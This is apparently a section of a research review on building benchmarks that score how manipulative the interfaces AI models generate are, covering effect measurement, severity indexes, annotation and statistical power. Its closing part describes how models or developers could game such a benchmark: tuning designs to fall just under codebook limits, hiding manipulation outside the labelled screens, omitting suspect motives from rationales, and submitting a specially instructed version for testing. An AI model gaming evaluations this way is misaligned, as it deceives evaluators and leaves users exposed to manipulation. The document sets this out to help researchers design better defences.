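The case for measuring effects on users is strong. An experiment can detect a trick that no taxonomy has named, and a red button that influences nobody doesn't raise the score. Annotators also don't have to settle whether a missing close button counts as obstruction. Luguri and Strahilevitz argue that the tests companies already use to compare versions could identify patterns manipulative enough to ban. The e-book study described earlier also supports measuring effects, because the label on which its annotators agreed perfectly had no significant link to what people chose.

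A small average effect can include a large effect on some users. If a dialog raises the share who stay by 25 percentage points among a fifth of users and has no effect on the rest, the average effect is 5 points. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's study, less educated participants were significantly more susceptible to the mild patterns. The participants in *SusBench* had a median age of 25, were well educated and shopped online every week, so a design they resist could still mislead many others.

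A design may also wrong someone who resists it. A fake review is a lie even if the shopper doesn't believe it, and a link that shames users for declining is insulting even if everyone clicks it. One participant in *SusBench* described such wording as "some moral pressure" but was used to it and could refuse. When a task had unnecessary steps, Tang and colleagues counted everyone who finished it as having avoided the pattern, although the steps had wasted their time.

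Guo and colleagues suspect that people resist false hierarchies because they see them so often. Under a score based only on effects, a trick would then look more acceptable as it became more common, and a model could fill its pages with familiar tricks without getting a worse score.

A design can change users' behaviour without harming them, so researchers who measure the change also need to ask what users wanted. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) used a browser extension to vary cookie banners at random while people browsed. They estimated that the best banner for consumers would have no dark patterns but would accept cookies if the visitor did nothing. Many annotators would flag that default, and it would presumably raise consent, but in their model it leaves consumers better off.

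Experiments also need many participants. If 20% of people stay with the neutral dialog and 30% with the original, an experiment needs about 290 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Testing all 1,080 components from the shop audit this way would take more than 600,000 viewings, or over 40,000 people if each looked at 15 components.

These replies are good reasons to keep labelling features, particularly false claims, which are wrong whether or not they work, but the labels still need testing. Researchers could take 100 generated components that each contain a suspect element, have annotators label them, make a neutral version of each, and spread a few thousand participants across the pairs. That would be too few participants to judge any single component, but enough to show whether the elements that annotators call deceptive change people's choices more than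 the other elements do. None of the experiments above made that comparison.

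## How should labels be combined into a benchmark score?

Researchers can score each model by the share of its artifacts labelled with at least one manipulative pattern, the average number of patterns per artifact, or a sum in which worse patterns count for more. These measures can rank the same models differently.

Suppose three models each write 100 cancellation dialogs. Model A puts one mild pattern in each of 60 dialogs, Model B puts two in each of 40, and Model C puts one serious pattern, weighted as five mild ones, in each of 20.

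| | Share with any pattern | Patterns per dialog | Weighted score per dialog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Model B | 40% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Model C | 20% | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Model A is the worst by share, Model B by count and Model C by weighted score.

### Shares and counts

The share of components that contain a deceptive design is the easiest measure to explain, and it depends least on how finely a taxonomy divides its categories. But it can't rise above 100%. All 72 deal banners in the shop audit by Chen and colleagues contained a deceptive design, so the share couldn't distinguish the four models on banners. A count of instances has no upper limit. When the prompt stressed business interests, the share rose by less than a third, but the number of instances rose by 71%, from 294 to 504, because more components were deceptive and those components contained more patterns on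 average (2.0, up from 1.6).

However, 175 of those 210 extra instances were interface interference, the category that includes the disputed colour psychology label. Longer outputs also tend to have higher counts, since a whole page has room for more patterns than a dialog, so counts are only comparable between models that did the same task.

### The Deception Severity Index

Neither measure distinguishes a shaming link from a hidden subscription. Lin proposes a Deception Severity Index that does, as part of the planned audit of Cursor, v0 and Framer AI. The idea comes from cybersecurity, where analysts score software vulnerabilities by severity. Reviewers would put each pattern in a tier according to the harm it could do:

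| Tier | Type of harm | Examples | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, safe | None | Cancelling is as easy as joining | 0 |
| 1, medium | Mental effort | Nagging pop-ups, shaming | 1 |
| 2, high | Time or privacy | Obstruction, terms in faint print, forced registration | 3 |
| 3, critical | Money or legal rights | A free trial that becomes a paid plan without warning, items slipped into the cart | 5 |

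The index multiplies the number of patterns in each tier by the tier's weight and adds up the results:

Index = 1 × (tier 1 patterns) + 3 × (tier 2 patterns) + 5 × (tier 3 patterns)

Lin has published no results for the 600 planned designs, so the index is only a proposal.

Its rankings would depend heavily on the weights. A tool with 40 mild patterns scores 40, and a tool with 6 critical ones scores 30. Raising the top weight from 5 to 10 reverses the ranking, because the second tool now scores 60. Lin gives no reason for choosing 1, 3 and 5, and knowing that one tier is worse than another doesn't determine how much worse it is. Researchers could instead publish the break-even point. Here, the second tool is worse if one critical pattern matters more than about 6.7 mild ones, and readers can decide whether it does.

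Some patterns could also belong to more than one tier. The green button in the first section's cancellation dialog is interface interference, which is tier 2, but a member who gives up on cancelling keeps paying, which suggests tier 3. Nobody has tested how well reviewers agree on the tiers. Still, whether a design makes users lose money, time or privacy is a more definite question for reviewers than how bad the design is.

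The total also combines results from different prompts, so a tool that follows instructions closely could get most of its score from the one prompt that openly asks for manipulation. Separate scores for each prompt would show this. Dividing each score by the number of designs would make it comparable with scores from audits of a different size.

A more serious problem is that any deceptive design the software misses would count as clean. Reviewers could correct the total by labelling a random sample of the unflagged designs. Suppose the software flags 240 of the 600 designs and reviewers confirm 200. They then label 60 of the 360 unflagged designs and find that 9, or 15%, are deceptive. At that rate, the software missed about 54 deceptive designs, and the estimated total rises from 200 to 254. With such a small sample, the number missed could be from about 30 to 95. Each tool should be sampled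 separately, because otherwise a tool whose deceptive designs the software tends to miss would score too well.

### Where could severity weights come from?

Weights can be based on what users object to. Google's survey found that people object most to patterns that cost them money, which fits Lin's top tier. Google also argues that a design can be highly unacceptable on a single dimension. An unwanted subscription is serious even if the only trick was a pre-ticked box, as is a fabricated testimonial even if nobody loses money. Averaging over several dimensions would dilute such cases, so it makes more sense to score a design by its worst dimension. Lin's table doesn't mention fake reviews, but they might count as mild social engineering and get a weight of only 1.

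Weighting labels by users' reactions alone would give too little weight to the patterns users are least likely to notice. In the car-dashboard study by MohajerAnsari and colleagues, forced consent provoked the strongest negative reactions, especially on confidence, trust and privacy. Sneaking and "privacy Zuckering", Brignull's name for getting people to share more personal data than they intended, provoked less open hostility, but the researchers suggest that such hidden patterns can still be consequential.

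Benchmark builders can avoid weights by reporting the shares of artifacts with any pattern, with a pattern in tier 2 or above, and with a critical pattern. For Model C in the first table, all three shares would be 20%, while Models A and B would have no critical patterns. Builders can also report a weighted total, provided they publish the counts for each tier so readers can substitute their own weights.

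### Graded scales

Another approach is to ask people for an overall rating. *Shedding light on assessing Dark Patterns* (van Nimwegen, Bergman and Akdag, 2022) presents the System Darkness Scale, which is modelled on a well-known usability questionnaire and has users rate a whole system after trying it. In its study, half of the 92 participants bought postcards in a web shop full of dark patterns, and half in a version with none. They then rated their agreement with 25 statements.

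The researchers kept the five statements whose answers were most closely related and most clearly separated high raters from low raters: that the system tricked users into unintended actions, did things they were not aware of, acted without their consent, pushed them into spending more than planned, and left them feeling deceived. Each answer scores from 0 to 4, and multiplying the sum by 5 gives a score from 0 to 100.

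Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently answers to different statements rise and fall together, was 0.5 for all 25 statements and 0.9 for the best ten. Alpha does not measure whether different people give the same system the same score. The increase may also be due to a scoring error. Twelve of the 25 statements were positive, such as "I felt that I had control", but all of the best ten were negative. The paper doesn't mention reversing the scores of the positive statements before adding them up. If the researchers didn't reverse them, that alone would explain why the first alpha was low and why none of the best ten statements were positive.

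van Nimwegen and colleagues acknowledge that a scale worded entirely in one direction is open to response bias, and that another kind of system might have produced different statements. They tested only the two extremes, so it is unknown whether the scale can separate two moderately manipulative shops. Users also can't easily report actions they were unaware of. The researchers suggest comparing users' scores with experts' to find patterns that people have stopped noticing, and this seems a better use for the scale than ranking models.

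Expert ratings aren't necessarily consistent either. In *AUV-BENCH*, a benchmark of visual quality (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), professional designers rated 1,395 web interfaces from 1 to 5 on eight aspects, with three designers per interface. The designers first studied 40 example pages, one for every score on every aspect. Even after the researchers removed seven designers who gave everything the same extreme score, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from only 0.33 for colour to 0.43 for layout. The average of three ratings was more reliable, at 0.60 to 0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect. By the standard formula for the reliability of averaged ratings, reaching 0.8 would take six to nine designers per interface.

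These ratings measure how pages look, but rating how manipulative a page is would require a similar overall impression. When Deng and colleagues deliberately damaged pages, for instance by spoiling the spacing, the overall score stayed the same in 83.5% of cases for Qwen3.7-Plus and 86.4% for Qwen3.8-Max. But given both versions side by side, Qwen3.8-Max identified the damaged one about 80% of the time. Specific questions and side-by-side comparisons therefore look more promising than a general score out of five.

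### Building the benchmark

The evidence so far suggests the following procedure for a benchmark of generated interfaces.

1. Choose tasks on which models can differ. In the shop audit, only 5.6% of search panels were deceptive, so they would separate models by share almost as poorly as deal banners. Each task needs a brief with the real prices, terms and stock levels, which both the model and the annotators can see. The builders should decide how much each type of task counts towards the total before they see any results.

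2. Write several versions of each kind of prompt. A plain request, a request that stresses sales and an openly manipulative one test different things, so each needs its own score. Several wordings of each reduce the risk that one unusual sentence decides the result.

3. Generate more than one artifact from each brief, at the settings that ordinary users get. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against lowering a model's temperature to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour under study.

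4. Add clean controls and seeded cases. A clean control is an honest design, preferably an assertive one, and a seeded case is an honest design to which the builders have added a known pattern. Deng and colleagues' method for visual faults would adapt well. They edited the source code of working pages and kept a damaged version only if checks confirmed that the intended fault was visible and nothing else had gone wrong. The two sets reveal annotators who are too strict or who overlook things, although seeded patterns may be easier to spot than natural ones.

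5. Have two annotators label every artifact independently. They shouldn't know which model produced it, and the order should be random, so that annotators who become stricter over time don't penalise whichever model comes last. They answer yes or no for each pattern and then choose a tier.

6. Keep disputed labels as distributions. When the two annotators disagree, three more people label the artifact, and the data set records "3 of 5" instead of forcing a yes. A random tenth of the undisputed artifacts should also go to three more people, since two annotators can agree by luck.

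7. If an LLM judge labels further artifacts, test it against the human labels for each pattern and each tested model, and correct its rates for the errors found. Camuffo and colleagues recommend repeating the labelling with several prompts, samples and models to see how much the results move. Deng and colleagues adjusted GPT-5.4's scores to match designers' ratings, separately for each aspect of design. They learned the adjustment from ratings of the benchmark's reference pages, however, so it may not hold for the pages that the tested models wrote.

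8. Calculate confidence intervals that treat each brief, not each artifact, as the independent unit.

9. Keep some briefs private, and give the codebook a version number. A model that does much better on the public briefs than on comparable private ones has probably learned the test. When the codebook changes, annotators should relabel a fixed set of old artifacts with the new version, which shows how much of any change in the scores comes from the rules.

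### Repeated outputs and confidence intervals

Two dialogs written from the same brief tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information than two dialogs from different briefs. The design effect measures the loss:

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of artifacts per brief, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same brief. Dividing the total number of artifacts by D gives the number of independent artifacts that would be equally informative.

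Grouped results can carry much less information than the same number of independent ones. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, ran each task 13 times and found design effects from 2.4 to 12.4, so the 13 runs gave as much information as about one to five independent runs. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error, the usual measure of chance error in an estimate. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small.

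One solution is to resample whole briefs at random many times, each with all its artifacts, and recalculate the score each time. The same paper uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. If the method often reports a significant difference between them, its intervals are too narrow.

### A small benchmark for cancellation dialogs

Suppose researchers want to compare four models. They write 150 briefs for invented companies, each stating what the membership includes, what it costs, how many steps it took to join, and whether returning members get their old price. Each model writes two dialogs per brief from a plain prompt, for 300 dialogs per model and 1,200 in total. The researchers add 50 clean controls and 50 seeded cases.

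Two annotators label all 1,300 dialogs, which takes 130 hours at three minutes per label. If they disagree on 15% of the dialogs, the extra labels for disputed dialogs and for a tenth of the others add about 45 hours.

The smallest difference between two models that the benchmark could reliably detect follows from a formula in Miller's paper:

δ = 2.8 × √[(V + W ÷ K) ÷ n]

- n is the number of briefs, and K is the number of dialogs per brief.
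- V is the variance, from brief to brief, of the gap between the two models' underlying rates.
- W is the variance between repeats of the same brief, added up over the two models.
- The factor 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size δ at the usual 5% significance level.

In the shop audit, 81.9% of cancellation components were deceptive, so 80% is a reasonable starting point. A yes/no result with that rate has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Assume that 30% of this (0.048) comes from differences between briefs and 70% (0.112) from differences between repeats, and that the two models' rates for each brief have a correlation of 0.5. Then:

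V = 2 × 0.048 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.048

W = 2 × 0.112 = 0.224

δ = 2.8 × √[(0.048 + 0.224 ÷ 2) ÷ 150] = 0.091

The benchmark could therefore detect differences between models of about 9 percentage points or more, such as 80% against 71%. If each model were given different briefs, the minimum would rise to about 10 points. The shop audit had 18 cancellation components per model, so it could detect only differences of roughly 40 points or more.

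The same 300 dialogs per model could be divided in other ways:

| Briefs | Dialogs per brief | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 8.4 points |
| 150 | 2 | 9.1 points |
| 60 | 5 | 11.0 points |
| 30 | 10 | 13.6 points |

Adding more briefs is better than repeating each brief more times. Chen and colleagues chose six repeats because earlier work had found that six captured most types of deceptive design, which is a good reason when the aim is to catalogue patterns. Two are enough for comparing models. Generating a second dialog for each brief, instead of adding more briefs, reduces precision by less than one point and lets researchers run a null test that compares each model's first dialogs with its second ones. If more than one of the four models showed a significant difference between the two sets, the intervals would be suspect.

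Three things would make the detectable difference larger. The first is the number of comparisons, because four models form six pairs and testing them all increases the risk of a false alarm. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, can apply Holm's correction, which demands stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. With that correction, the difference would have to be about 11 points for the benchmark to have an 80% chance of detecting it in any given pair. The detectable difference is also about 11 points for a single pair if newer models produce deceptive dialogs only half the time, because yes/no results vary most at 50%. Finally, labelling errors make a difference harder to detect by shrinking the observed gap. If the final labels catch 90% of deceptive dialogs and pass 90% of clean ones, a true difference of 11 points will look like one of about 9.

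A non-significant difference would not show that two models are equally manipulative. The 95% interval would extend about 6 points either way, so the true rates could differ by 5 points even if the observed rates were identical.

Models are harder to compare on rarer patterns. If one model makes a false claim about the returning member's price in 10% of its dialogs, another would have to do so in about 17% for the benchmark to detect the difference reliably. Critical patterns may be rarer still, and comparing models on them would require either many more briefs or tasks chosen to provoke them, such as free-trial sign-ups.

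Researchers could also use the human labels to test an LLM judge for a larger benchmark, but only for common patterns. If 80% of a model's dialogs contain manipulation, about 60 are clean, which is enough to measure a specificity of 0.90 to within about 8 points. A pattern that appears in 5% of dialogs has only 15 cases per model. If the judge caught 12 of them, its true recall could be from about 55% to 93%.

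### Better scores without less manipulation

Private briefs make it harder for developers to train a model on the test, but developers can still train it on the codebook. If the codebook allows one button to be up to twice as large as the other, the model may learn to make it 1.9 times as large. The benchmark should therefore record the ratio as well as the label, so that a cluster of designs just under the limit is easy to see.

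A model could also score better by producing less, since a blank page contains no deceptive design and gets a perfect score. Deng and colleagues gave failed pages a zero, which is the worst possible score for visual quality, but the same rule would reward failed pages in a benchmark that counts manipulative patterns. A benchmark for cancellation dialogs therefore has to check that the dialog works, for instance by having a program follow the link and confirm that the membership ends. It should also report refusals separately from failures, because refusing is a good response to a request for a cancellation flow that traps people but is no use to someone who asked for an ordinary one.

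Developers might also replace tricks that annotators notice with tricks they miss. For example, a model that stops writing shaming links and starts leaving out the renewal price may score better, even though people resist shaming fairly well and hidden information usually works on them. A checklist of required facts would catch many such omissions. Developers could also exploit severity weights, since replacing one critical pattern with four mild ones lowers Lin's index from 5 to 4. That change may well help users, but only if the weights are right.

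A model can move manipulation to places the benchmark doesn't cover. If annotators see only the dialog, the model can put the warning about the lost discount in a follow-up email or on the next screen. Labelling whole flows, including any emails, would reduce the reward for doing this. A model can also learn to leave suspect motives out of its design rationale, which is another reason for annotators to label designs before reading the rationale.

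A company could improve its score without changing the model. It could submit a version with a hidden instruction to avoid dark patterns, then sell a website builder whose instructions stress sales. Testers should therefore buy access to the finished product as a customer would. A company that tests its own model could also try many prompts and publish the most favourable result. Camuffo and colleagues warn of the same temptation for researchers who label text with language models. Registering the briefs, prompts and number of runs in advance, and publishing every run, would make such selection much harder to hide.
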